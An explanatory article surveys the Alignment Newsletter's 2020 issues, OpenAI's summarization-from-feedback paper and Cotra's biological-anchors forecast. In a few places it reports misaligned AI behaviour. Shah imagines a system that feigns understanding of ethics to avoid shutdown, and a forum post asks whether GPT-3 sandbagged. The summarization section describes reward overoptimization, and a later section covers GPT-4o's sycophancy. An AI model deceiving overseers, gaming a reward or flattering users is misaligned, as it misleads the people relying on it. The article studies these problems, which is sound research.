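# The Alignment Newsletter from July to September 2020, and three works of that September: learning to summarize, biological anchors, and AGI safety from first principles

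## The newsletter and its issues from July to September 2020

The Alignment Newsletter was a digest of research on AI alignment that Rohin Shah started in April 2018 and sent out most weeks until early 2022. Alignment means getting an AI system to try to do what its designers or users want. This is different from competence. A mistake such as misreading an X-ray does not by itself make a system misaligned, but even a very capable system is misaligned if it pursues something its users do not want. Many of the newsletter's writers and readers worried about alignment because they expected AI to become much more capable than it was in 2020. They had in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a very wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people, and transformative AI, which would affect the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

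In the summer of 2020, most of these readers were also thinking about GPT-3, a language model. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, and training adjusts the numbers in it, called parameters or weights, until the outputs improve. The first stage of training a language model is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict each next piece of text in a collection. The collection can be enormous because nobody has to label the text by hand.

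The AI company OpenAI published GPT-3 at the end of May 2020. The largest version had 175 billion parameters, and it differed from its predecessor mainly in size. If a user wrote a few worked examples of a task and then a new case, GPT-3 could often do the task without further training. In #119, Shah summarized a test by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which had multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from international law to college mathematics. The largest GPT-3 averaged 43.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. It got almost 70% on US foreign policy but did no better than chance on college chemistry. All the smaller versions scored about the same as guessing.

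That is a modest score, but the gap between the large version and the small ones suggested that more computation might bring more ability, which matters for predicting when transformative AI might come. The other worry was alignment, because GPT-3 had learned to continue text, and a plausible continuation of a bad answer is another bad answer. The archive of GreaterWrong, a mirror of the discussion forum LessWrong, lists five posts from four days in July with GPT-3 in the title. One described alignment as a bottleneck to the model's usefulness. Another offered OpenAI $1,000 to show whether the model was "deliberately" pretending to be stupider than it was. The archive also lists a 1 October post by Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, on hiring people to help align GPT-3.

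### How the newsletter worked

Shah was a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. According to the introduction to his talk *What's been happening in AI alignment?*, he was best known for the newsletter. Each issue opened with one or more highlights, the items that Shah thought other alignment researchers most needed to know. Shorter sections followed on topics such as forecasting, machine ethics and reinforcement learning (training a system with rewards for its actions), and then news of jobs and workshops. Every item had a summary signed by its writer, and most also had a separate, signed paragraph of opinion. Issue #119 included summaries by five people besides Shah.

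Shah often posted a draft summary as a comment under the original work, where its author could object before the issue went out. Robert Miles read the issues aloud for a podcast, and a public spreadsheet held every summary. Shah eventually recommended the spreadsheet to busy people, who could skip the weekly email and search for a paper when they came across it.

The newsletter had a small readership. Shah counted 889 subscribers after its first year and 2,443 in spring 2021, of whom about 39% opened a given email. By May 2022 it had more than 2,600 subscribers, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* entry.

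In a retrospective after three years of the newsletter, Shah advised readers, "Don't treat it as an evaluation of people's work." He chose items partly by how well they fitted his own understanding of alignment, and he said that even by that standard he often misjudged how important a piece of work was. When he was lukewarm about a paper, talking to its authors almost always raised his opinion of it. He also selected for usefulness to researchers, so he might leave out solid incremental progress on a known problem because they would learn little from it. As his views settled, he covered fewer papers at greater length. The fourteen issues from this quarter are therefore a record of the field as one well-informed person selected it, and other researchers would have picked quite a different set.

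The newsletter stopped appearing weekly in January 2022. When Shah returned on 5 July with #172, he explained that he had been busy and a bit tired of writing it, and that he could no longer promise an issue a week. One more issue, #173, followed. It is the last entry in both Shah's index of every issue, *Alignment Newsletter* (2018), and the feed of his *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, where it is dated 21 July 2022.

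### The fourteen issues and the three works of September

Shah reposted each issue on LessWrong, and the dates below are the repost dates from the archive of GreaterWrong (2020). Dates marked "about" are estimates based only on the newsletter's weekly schedule.

| Issue | Date in 2020 | Title |
|---|---|---|
| #106 | 1 July | Evaluating generalization ability of learned reward models |
| #107 | 16 July | The convergent instrumental subgoals of goal-directed agents |
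| #108 | 16 July | Why we should scrutinize arguments for AI risk |
| #109 | 22 July | Teaching neural nets to generalize the way humans would |
| #110 | about 29 July | Learning features from human feedback to enable reward learning |
| #111 | 5 August | The Circuits hypotheses for deep learning |
| #112 | 13 August | Engineering a Safer World |
| #113 | 19 August | Checking the ethical intuitions of large language models |
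| #114 | about 26 August | Theory-inspired safety solutions for powerful Bayesian RL agents |
| #115 | about 2 September | AI safety research problems in the AI-GA framework |
| #116 | 9 September | How to make explanations of neurons compositional |
| #117 | about 16 September | How neural nets would fare under the TEVV framework |
| #118 | 23 September | Risks, solutions, and prioritization in a world with many AI systems |
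| #119 | 30 September | AI safety when agents are shaped by environments, not rewards |

GreaterWrong has #107 and #108 going up in the same minute, so subscribers may well have had #107 by email a week earlier.

Of the three September works that have their own sections below, only OpenAI's paper on training a language model to write summaries that people prefer appeared in the newsletter before the quarter ended. OpenAI released it in the first days of the month, and Shah covered it in #116, below the lead item. On 18 September, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, posted a draft report on when transformative AI will arrive. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, she dates the main work to between May 2019 and July 2020, so she had nearly finished when GPT-3 came out. Richard Ngo's sequence "AGI safety from first principles", which sets out the case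 that AGI could be dangerous, began on 28 September. GreaterWrong dates its conclusion to 4 October, so only the first half strictly dates from September.

Cotra's report and Ngo's sequence were the lead items of #121 and #122. Issue #120 came out on 7 October and #123 on 28 October, so at one issue a week, these two came out on 14 and 21 October. Neither work had led an earlier issue, but their subjects had. Issues #107 and #108 were about the argument for AI risk, and #106 and #110 were about learning from people what to reward.

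### What a network has learned

Looking inside a network could help show whether it is pursuing the wrong thing. Issue #111 led with the Circuits thread, a series of articles by Chris Olah and colleagues in the online journal *Distill*. They set out to understand InceptionV1, an image classifier, neuron by neuron. It has around 10,000 neurons, which are units that each combine many inputs into one number.

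They proposed that people can understand a network's features, which are the patterns its neurons respond to. Some neurons in early layers, for instance, respond to curves at a particular angle. They also proposed that the weights connecting features are understandable and form small working mechanisms, called circuits. For example, a neuron that detects cars draws on earlier neurons that detect windows, car bodies and wheels. Its weights make windows count in favour of a car at the top of the image patch and against it at the bottom. Finally, they proposed that different networks, trained on different tasks, form similar features and circuits. This is called universality, or "convergent learning" in the explainer *What are circuits in interpretability?*, which uses both terms.

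Universality had the least evidence of the three claims, and if it fails, each new network has to be deciphered from scratch. The claim about features also had a problem, since some neurons respond to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars.

In the lead item of #116, Jesse Mu and a colleague ran into the same difficulty with a more automatic method. They used images in which people had labelled every pixel. For each neuron, they compared the region where it was active with the region carrying a label, and scored the match as the area of their overlap divided by the total area they covered. Earlier work had tried one label at a time, but Mu searched through logical combinations of labels and found neurons that matched descriptions like "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Other neurons matched only a jumble, such as "operating room OR castle OR bathroom". In a language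 network, many neurons had learned shortcuts, such as treating the word "nobody" as a strong clue to whether one sentence contradicts another.

The researchers could use the descriptions to make the network misclassify a scene, by pasting in a crude image that should excite a neuron according to its formula. This is better evidence of understanding than a plausible caption, though the method can find only concepts that someone has already labelled.

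Work of this kind has since become its own field, called mechanistic interpretability. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) still builds on features and on hypotheses about how networks represent them. Its list of unsolved problems includes scaling up the methods, automating them and interpreting a whole network.

Issue #113 covered work on the same question that asked language models about right and wrong. Hendrycks and a partly overlapping group of colleagues had built ETHICS, a dataset of roughly 100,000 short examples. The model has to judge, for instance, whether someone who treats a customer's sick pets can reasonably claim to deserve a new car in return, or whether pushing an elderly man in a wheelchair to the ground is acceptable. The team avoided trolley problems and wrote cases on which most people agree. As a check, Indian annotators labeled the commonsense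 part and agreed with 93.9% of the existing labels. The team attributed most of the disagreements to unfamiliar idioms, but thought some might reflect real differences in values.

Shah called the paper the best he had seen on getting AI systems to understand what people want, but he spent most of his opinion doubting how much that would help. He argued that an AI system able to cause a catastrophe would have to understand people very well anyway. He was worried about a system that understands human norms but does not care about them. Such a system would pass the test, because answering correctly keeps its operators from switching it off. His best argument for the dataset was that developers might use it to train a model to care about those norms, though he said he did not know whether this would work.

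The same issue included a more hopeful argument about this gap, by John Wentworth. Networks trained to predict the world tend to learn natural categories such as "tree", and Wentworth thought there was about a 70% chance that they would learn human values in a similarly simple form. He gave the next step, in which further training makes a system act on that internal model, only a 10 to 20% chance. Shah agreed with the general direction but thought human values were too unsettled to be a safe target, because they don't cover every situation and they change. He preferred to have a system aim at being helpful, which he thought was also a natural category and would still be a suitable target if what people want changed.

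### Where an agent's goals come from

In the work described so far, a developer chooses a training signal and then checks the result. Two lead items dealt with training in which the developer chooses much less.

Ngo's earlier sequence, "Shaping Safer Goals", came first in #119. It starts from evolution, which produced people who can learn chess and want to win at it, though nothing in the ancestral environment rewarded chess. If AGI comes out of many agents competing and cooperating in a rich environment, the reward the designers specify may be a poor guide to what the agents end up wanting, and the designers would do better to think about the environment. Ngo suggested building in obedience by dividing abilities between agents. If agent A is stronger than agent B but sees less of the world, and the two share a goal, A has a reason to learn to follow B's instructions. Another suggestion was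 to use competitive environments only to get intelligence started, then move the agents to simpler, safer training. Ngo also considered an AGI made up of many cooperating agents, which people could restrain without retraining by reducing the number of agents or the communication between them.

None of these ideas had been tested in experiments, and Nicholas, who wrote the summary, said experiments would make them much more convincing to him. Shah did not expect any particular idea to be very useful, but he was glad to have them because so little was known about how interaction shapes agents. The obedience proposal looks the most vulnerable to the agent's own reasoning, because A learns to obey B while B sees more, and it is unclear why A would keep obeying once it can see for itself.

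Issue #115 covered the safety of AI-generating algorithms, the "AI-GA" of its title, which Jeff Clune had proposed. Most researchers expect to invent the parts of an AGI by hand and then put them together. Clune would instead have a search process find the network's design and learning method and create its training environments. Such a search is called open-ended if it is meant to keep producing new things indefinitely. Adrien Ecoffet, Clune and Joel Lehman then asked what safety would require, and mostly listed open questions built around one tension. An open-ended search is valuable because it produces things nobody thought of, but for the same reason nobody can predict what it will produce.

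How bad this is depends on whether open-ended searches tend to produce similar results. Biology gives evidence both ways. Evolution has produced eyes and wings several times, but people who intervene in ecosystems are regularly surprised by the results. Researchers can at least test the question on a computer by copying a search partway through, running the copies with different random numbers, and measuring how much they diverge.

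Clune has continued to hold that these algorithms raise safety problems of their own, citing the 2020 paper in the slides *Open-ended Agent Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*. *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (2025) treats the problem as still open. It calls for oversight, constraints and safety tests that keep adapting as the system changes, since a test written for an earlier version may miss what the system has since learned to do.

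### The system around the machine

Issue #112 consisted of Shah's long summary of *Engineering a Safer World*, a book by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson about systems such as aircraft and chemical plants. Leveson criticizes the habit of treating safety as reliability. On that view, an accident happens when a part fails to meet its specification, and investigators trace the chain of events back to a root cause.

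Leveson argues that reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A water tank made of stronger material will burst less often, but the water will be under much higher pressure when it does. Software can meet its specification and still cause a crash if the specification is wrong. Leveson also thinks the search for a root cause usually stops at the first person who did something unexpected. On Flight 965, a pilot typed "R" for a waypoint named Rozo, which the paper chart marked with that letter. The flight computer used different names and listed options that didn't include Rozo. A pilot picked the first entry, and the plane turned and flew into a mountain. The accident report blamed the pilots. In later litigation the software's maker was found 17% liable, which Leveson regards as an exception.

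Her alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. Controllers at every level, from an autopilot up to a regulator, are supposed to enforce constraints such as a minimum height above terrain. Each controller relies on a model of the thing it controls, and many accidents happen because that model no longer matches reality, as happened in the cockpit of Flight 965. An investigator using STAMP asks why control failed at each level, and so finds several things to fix. Leveson adds that organizations drift towards risk when nothing goes wrong for a while, so someone must have the job of resisting that drift.

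Shah thought this useful for AI governance, where the system to be controlled is a society with many levels. He thought it much less useful for alignment, because a neural network is close to a single block, and nobody has a language for its inner levels or a way to control them. That seems right for one network in isolation, but it is less convincing for the many interacting systems discussed in #118 and #119, which have levels and channels of communication that a controller could act on. OpenAI may have seen value in the approach, since #116 carried its advertisement for a senior systems safety engineer, and Shah read the job as applying Leveson's principles to AI development.

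### Does economic history point to faster growth?

Issue #116 also included a paper by Ben Garfinkel, whose doubts about the classic arguments for AI risk were the subject of #108. The paper is about whether history gives any reason to expect economic growth to speed up sharply. If it does, forecasts of transformative AI within decades seem less strange.

The case for a speed-up rests on what Garfinkel calls the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis. More people have more ideas, better technology supports more people, and so the growth rate itself rises with population. In the simplest version the growth rate is proportional to population P:

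(1/P) · dP/dt = kP, which gives P(t) = 1 / (k(T − t)).

Under exponential growth, every doubling takes the same amount of time. Here a doubling from P takes 1/(2kP), so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings would be complete by the finite date T. This is the "singularity" in the paper's title. Nobody expects the population to become infinite, but growth would become extremely fast before this pattern broke down.

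Garfinkel agrees that growth rates have risen since about the Industrial Revolution, but he finds little support for the hypothesis in the thousands of years before it. The data for that period are noisy and, if anything, fit constant growth rates better than hyperbolic ones. The Industrial Revolution may instead have been a one-off transition to faster growth that has since levelled out.

Shah was unsure how much to change his view. Both accounts are compatible with a future acceleration, although the hyperbolic one predicts it more strongly. He thought the hyperbolic account still deserved some extra credence for its simplicity and the theory behind it, because weak support in poor data does not refute it. The paper also leaves open the possibility that AI could itself start a second transition by supplying the ideas that a larger population once did. But it weakens the argument that long-run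 history makes such a change likely anyway, so a forecaster who accepts the point needs another starting place, such as the cost of computation, which Cotra used.

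## Training a model to summarize from human comparisons

Issue #116 also summarized *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a 2020 paper on the alignment worry that GPT-3 had raised. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to write short summaries of Reddit posts, using people's judgments of which of two summaries was better.

The team saw two problems with training a model to reproduce human-written summaries. The training doesn't treat inventing a fact as worse than choosing a different synonym, and the model learns from careless summaries as well as careful ones. ROUGE, the usual automatic score, was little help because it measures how much wording a summary shares with a human-written one, and readers often disagree with its ratings. Summarization suited the experiment because people can usually say which summary they prefer, though nobody can write down a formula for that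 preference. The team's longer-term concern was that more capable systems would make mistakes that are harder to spot and do more damage.

### The method

The team started from pretrained models built like GPT-3, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. They trained each to predict the summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, known as TL;DRs ("too long; didn't read"). From about 3 million posts, they kept 123,169 with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (words or parts of words). About two thirds of these posts concerned relationships.

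Next the team collected 64,832 human comparisons of summaries. OpenAI used about 80 contractors, according to its accompanying blog post, *learning to summarize with human feedback*, and paid them by the hour so that they had no reason to rush. A labeler first read two summaries without seeing the post they summarized and wrote down what each seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that the post would have cleared up. Then the labeler read the post and chose the better summary. The researchers also did many comparisons themselves, answered questions in a shared chat room and fired the labelers who did worst.

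Reinforcement learning needs far more judgments than that, so the team trained a reward model to predict them. This was a copy of the supervised model with a new output layer that produces a single number, r(x, y), for a post x and a summary y. For each comparison, training reduces this loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_preferred) − r(x, y_other))

Here y_preferred is the summary the labeler chose, y_other is the one the labeler rejected, and log is the natural logarithm. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. Suppose two summaries score 1.8 and 0.6. The difference is 1.2, and σ(1.2) is about 0.77, so the scores imply a 77% chance that a labeler prefers the first. The loss is 0.26 if the labeler did prefer it and 1.46 if the labeler chose the other, in which case training changes the scores much more. The loss depends only on differences between scores,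 so the team could choose any zero point, and they used the average score of the Reddit users' summaries.

The last step trains the policy, which is the model that writes the summaries. It begins as another copy of the supervised model. It writes a summary, receives one reward for the whole text, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts its weights to make high-reward summaries more likely. The team ran this for a million summaries. The reward was not simply the reward model's score:

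R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

π_RL(y|x) is the probability that the policy now gives to summary y for post x, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability that the original supervised model gives to it. The logarithm is large when the policy has become much more likely than the supervised model to write this particular summary. Its average over the policy's own summaries is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The number β sets how much this distance costs.

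The main runs used β = 0.05. A summary that scores 3.0 with a log ratio of 40 therefore gets a final reward of 3.0 − 0.05 × 40 = 1.0. A summary that scores 2.0 with a log ratio of 10 gets 1.5, so training favours it despite its lower score. In a 40-token summary, a log ratio of 40 means that each token is on average only 2.7 times as likely as before. The final policies had average log ratios of 18 for the small model and 14 for the large one, which gave average penalties of 0.9 and 0.7 points.

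The penalty keeps the policy from writing the same kind of summary every time. It also keeps the summaries close to the ones labelers compared, where the reward model's scores can be trusted.

The cycle can then repeat with summaries from the new policy. The team did this in a few large batches, each time retraining the reward model on all the labels collected so far. The first reward model was trained on about 10,800 comparisons and the final ones on more than 64,000. The team had no systematic plan for which policies to sample from and thought a simpler procedure would probably have worked as well.

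### What the labelers preferred

Labelers preferred the small feedback model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The large feedback model reached about 70%, partly because labelers tended to like longer summaries and the policies learned to write up to the length limit. A statistical correction for length lowers the large model's figure to about 65%.

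The labels seem to have been about as good as the researchers could have produced. On one set of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Disagreement among careful people on about a quarter of these comparisons limits how accurate any reward model could be.

The team then tried the models on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, without further training, and asked labelers to rate the summaries from 1 to 7.

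| Source of the news summary | Average length (characters) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B model, supervised training on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7B model, human feedback on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B model, supervised training on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| Reference summaries by people | 314 | 5.54 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The feedback model nearly matched a model trained on news, with summaries a little over half as long. This is good evidence that it had learned something about summaries in general and not just about Reddit. The last row, however, raises doubts about the quality of the reference summaries, and outscoring weak references would not prove much. The researchers looked at 20 cases in which labelers had rated the opening sentences far above the reference. In 13, the reference left out a key point, often because its writer assumed that readers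 had seen the headline, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article.

The reward model did well on most direct tests. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the large reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. When labelers made small edits to improve a summary, it scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, nearly as often as other people preferred it (84.1%). But the model was biased toward longer summaries. When the edits made the summary shorter, it scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

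### Pushing the score too far

To see how far they could trust the reward model, the team trained a series of policies against an earlier version of it, with smaller and smaller penalties. The summaries improved at first. With more optimization, labelers liked them less while the reward model predicted they would like them more, an effect called overoptimization. Eventually, higher scores went with worse summaries.

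The most extreme policy wrote in a strange dialect. Its summary of a Reddit post complaining that a landlord had left a fridge broken for a month began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ended with a crude plea for help. It used almost the same template for a post about taking up gymnastics. Labelers had probably never compared summaries like these, so the reward model had no examples to learn from that they were bad.

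OpenAI found that the best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the top 1% of those written by Reddit users, and that optimizing further made the summaries worse. Optimizing for ROUGE failed in the same way but sooner, and its best summaries were much worse. Doubling the reward model's size raised its accuracy by only about 1.8 percentage points, and doubling the data raised it by about 1.1. The penalty limits how far the policy can exploit the reward model's errors but does not correct them, and the team still needed people to read the results to know which value of β was safe.

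### Shah's opinion and an early critic

Shah compared the paper with work from 2017 that had used human comparisons to train simulated robots and Atari players, and listed three differences. The OpenAI team put much more effort into label quality. They collected labels in large batches instead of continuously, which Shah thought was mainly a practical convenience, because researchers can examine a batch as a whole. They also started from a model that had already been through pretraining and supervised training. Shah added that beating the Reddit users' summaries did not make the model superhuman, because those summaries varied in quality. OpenAI also wrote that its models had probably not reached human level.

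Shah viewed the paper favourably, as a preview of reward learning at scale. He concluded that data quality becomes very important and that, even with a very large model, the reward cannot be optimized without limit. The second conclusion went slightly beyond the evidence, since the overoptimized policies had trained against a reward model of only 1.3 billion parameters. Later work has mostly supported that conclusion.

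The blogger nostalgebraist was more sceptical in *on learning to summarize* (2020). As far as nostalgebraist could tell, the people who judged the final summaries were the same people whose preferences had trained the model, so it would be surprising if they had not liked the result. Nostalgebraist also doubted that reinforcement learning was necessary. If a model writes "Paris, the capital of Canada", a labeler could mark the wrong word, and the model could learn from that directly.

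The paper partly answers the second point by testing best-of-N sampling, in which the supervised model writes N summaries and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Labelers found these about as good as summaries from reinforcement learning with the same average reward. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from the reward model, and reinforcement learning mainly avoids the need to generate many summaries each time. Nobody knows how well plain supervised training would have done with the same amount of labelers' time, because the team could not afford to collect that many high-quality examples.

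### From summaries to instructions

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, better addressed the complaint about labelers. The researchers applied the same steps to GPT-3, but with a wide range of requests from OpenAI's customers, from brainstorming to answering questions. They hired 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the outputs. They also asked a separate group of labelers, who had produced none of the training data, to judge the results. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the contractors did.

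Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only the text provided, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The training also made the models worse at some standard language tests, which the team called an "alignment tax". They reduced this effect by mixing some of the original pretraining into the new training.

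Ouyang and colleagues said they had aligned the model to the preferences of their labelers and of the researchers who instructed them, and they did not claim that these preferences represented human values in general. This distinction hardly matters for summaries, but it matters a good deal when people ask a model about politics or their health.

### Can developers test a reward model in advance?

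Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) became a standard part of training language models. That gave developers a practical reason to care about overoptimization, since they want to know whether a reward model is good before they spend money training against it.

The natural test of a reward model is accuracy, or how often it gives the better of two answers the higher score. RewardBench, an early benchmark, measured this. But *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the best reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results after training. In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) got more useful predictions by testing how well reward models picked the best of several answers, but they checked those predictions against best-of-N sampling, not reinforcement learning.

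In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 100 reward models on sets of four answers, with only one right answer per set in most subjects. A reward model's score on this test predicted its results in best-of-N sampling well. The score was also helpful for reinforcement learning, but it didn't guarantee good results, and performance could fall badly if the reward model and the policy came from different model families. This fits what happened in 2020. Best-of-N sampling can only choose among answers that the original model writes, while reinforcement learning can move the policy towards text that the reward model has never seen.

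*R-Align* (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each of two reward models that had similar benchmark scores. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but only one policy kept getting better. The other collapsed on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests, which a developer who watched only the reward would have missed.

Shah's lesson needs a small qualification, because a larger reward model can take more optimization before it fails, though not an unlimited amount. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a policy trained against a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its score largely by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, the length stayed much more stable and the results were better.

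Accuracy may be a poor predictor of training results partly because it counts every mistake equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some wrong rankings do no harm during training and a few even help. Measures that weigh errors by the damage they do usually predicted the results better than plain accuracy, but the correlation could still be weak. For now, the only dependable test is to train the policy and have someone read what it writes.

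### When people reward what looks good

All of this assumes that the human judgments are right. But a person comparing two answers rewards the one that looks better, so a policy can learn to write answers that seem good but aren't. Ngo's sequence treats the difficulty of identifying good behaviour as part of the case for risk from AGI. There is now plenty of evidence for a milder version of the problem, flattery, which researchers call "sycophancy".

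On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later began to withdraw it. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller explanation. The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had each looked fine separately, had together weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy, and users in a trial seemed to like the model. OpenAI released it because of their approval and later called that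 the wrong decision. User approval was a poor check for sycophancy because training on it had helped cause the problem.

Both users and evaluators reward agreement. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues examined a set of comparisons collected by the AI company Anthropic and found that evaluators were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs.

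Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, showed how a small bias of this kind grows. If training fully maximizes a reward with the kind of penalty used in 2020, the final probability of an answer is proportional to its original probability times e^(r/β), where r is its score. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim half the time and corrects it the other half, and agreeing answers score 0.1 points higher. With β = 0.05, agreement becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely relative to correction, so the model agrees 88% of the time after training. Real training doesn't fully maximize the reward, but it pushes in the same direction. The effect almost disappears if the original model nearly always corrects the user, because there is very little agreement to amplify.

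One reply to the objection, which OpenAI gave in 2020, is to help people judge better by giving labelers tools, perhaps including AI systems, for checking answers that would otherwise take a lot of research to verify. The GPT-4o episode gives this some support, since a few attentive testers sensed a problem that the general approval had hidden, but the approach only works if the company listens to such people.

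Shapira and colleagues would correct the reward instead, by subtracting a penalty for agreement just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing. This is a neat solution to a known bias, but it doesn't address biases that nobody has thought to measure, and it works only if the developer can recognize when the user's belief is false.

The third reply is to avoid human judgment where a computer can check the answer. A program can run code against tests or verify a mathematical proof, and flattery does not raise the reward. As Shapira and colleagues point out, if such a reward favours bad answers, the check is wrong and someone can fix it. By contrast, a reward model that learned from its labelers to favour agreement may have represented their preferences quite accurately. However, no program can check whether advice is tactful or an explanation is clear, so developers tend to use both kinds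 of reward. OpenAI says its rewards in 2025 covered whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether they followed the company's written rules, and whether users liked them.

Training also now uses human comparisons less directly. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a language model after pretraining, still has an RLHF stage, but it uses only the prompts from a well-known set of human comparisons, not the labelers' choices. An existing, publicly available reward model scores the policy's answers. The developers also subtract a penalty for length, to counter the same bias toward longer outputs that Stiennon and colleagues had measured in their reward model six years earlier.

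## Estimating the arrival of transformative AI from biology

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) used the cost of computation to estimate when a developer could first afford to train a transformative model. A model is transformative if using it wherever profitable would raise world economic growth to 20–30% a year, roughly ten times the usual rate.

Cotra divided the problem into four questions. How much computation would it take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods? How quickly will better algorithms reduce that amount? How quickly will computation get cheaper? How much will someone spend on a single training run? The first two answers determine how much computation a developer would need in a given year, and the last two determine how much it could buy.

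Computation is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 of them. Cotra spent most of her effort estimating how much computation training would take, where the plausible answers span more than twenty powers of ten, and relatively little on the other three questions, as *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* (2022) pointed out.

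### Six estimates of the training cost

Nobody could measure how much computation it takes to train a transformative model, because none had been trained. Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and looked for biological quantities that might indicate how much computation is needed to produce it. She called these biological anchors.

Four of the six anchors start from an estimate of how fast the brain computes. Cotra put this at about 10^15 FLOP per second, drawing on a study the newsletter had covered in #118, though the true figure could be far higher or lower. She then multiplied it by ten, partly because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. As a rough check, she compared AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, with a bee, whose brain uses about as much computation. She thought it reasonable to call the two about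 equally sophisticated.

If a network running at 10^16 FLOP per second resembled the networks of 2020, it would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, roughly 1,700 times as many as GPT-3. Cotra estimated that the number of training examples a network needs grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8, so a network ten times larger needs about six times as many examples.

The last ingredient is the length of each example, which Cotra called the effective horizon. It is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. For a horizon of H seconds, her estimates centre on roughly

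10^16 FLOP per second × H seconds per example × 10^14 examples = H × 10^30 FLOP.

These are subjective seconds. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much as a person does in one second, which is three or four words when reading.

Cotra was most uncertain about the horizon, the length of each training example. Predicting the next word has a horizon of about a second. But a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, and AlphaStar needed 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft to reach a level that professionals reach in a few. Evolution seems to have produced efficient learners by selecting them over generations that lasted months or years. If training has to work similarly, the horizon could be that long.

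There are also reasons to expect shorter horizons. Human feedback of the kind OpenAI used for summaries can reward a good step immediately, even if it pays off much later, just as adults praise a child for doing homework. A long decision may break down into short pieces of reasoning. Skills learned on short tasks may also carry over to long ones. OpenAI's Dota system beat people at matches lasting about 20 minutes, although it had trained with a horizon of only about two minutes.

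Cotra split the range into three anchors and added three others.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median training cost with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles one person's growth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-like speed, examples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like speed, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
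| Medium horizon | Brain-like speed, examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-like speed, examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the work of all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The weights sum to 90%. The other 10% covers the possibility that all the anchors are too low, in which case Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

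The lifetime estimate begins with a brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000 because machine learning needs much more data than people do. For example, a person would take about 3,000 years to read GPT-3's training text. Even with this increase, the estimate implied a large chance that a company could already have trained a transformative model for $1 billion or less, and no company had. Cotra therefore ruled out amounts of training compute below AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP and assigned less probability to those up to 10^27, which raised the median to 10^28.

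The genome anchor comes from the observation that evolution searched through compact genomes, not through every possible large brain. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, and a model with that many parameters would need far fewer examples. Cotra doubted that researchers could design one. To test the idea, she considered a model, somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain, that could learn new video games as fast as a person. She estimated that an ordinary network would cost about $200 million to train to do this, so it was no surprise that nobody had done it. If the genome anchor were right, the cost would be under $3 million, so researchers' failure to produce such a model was evidence against it.

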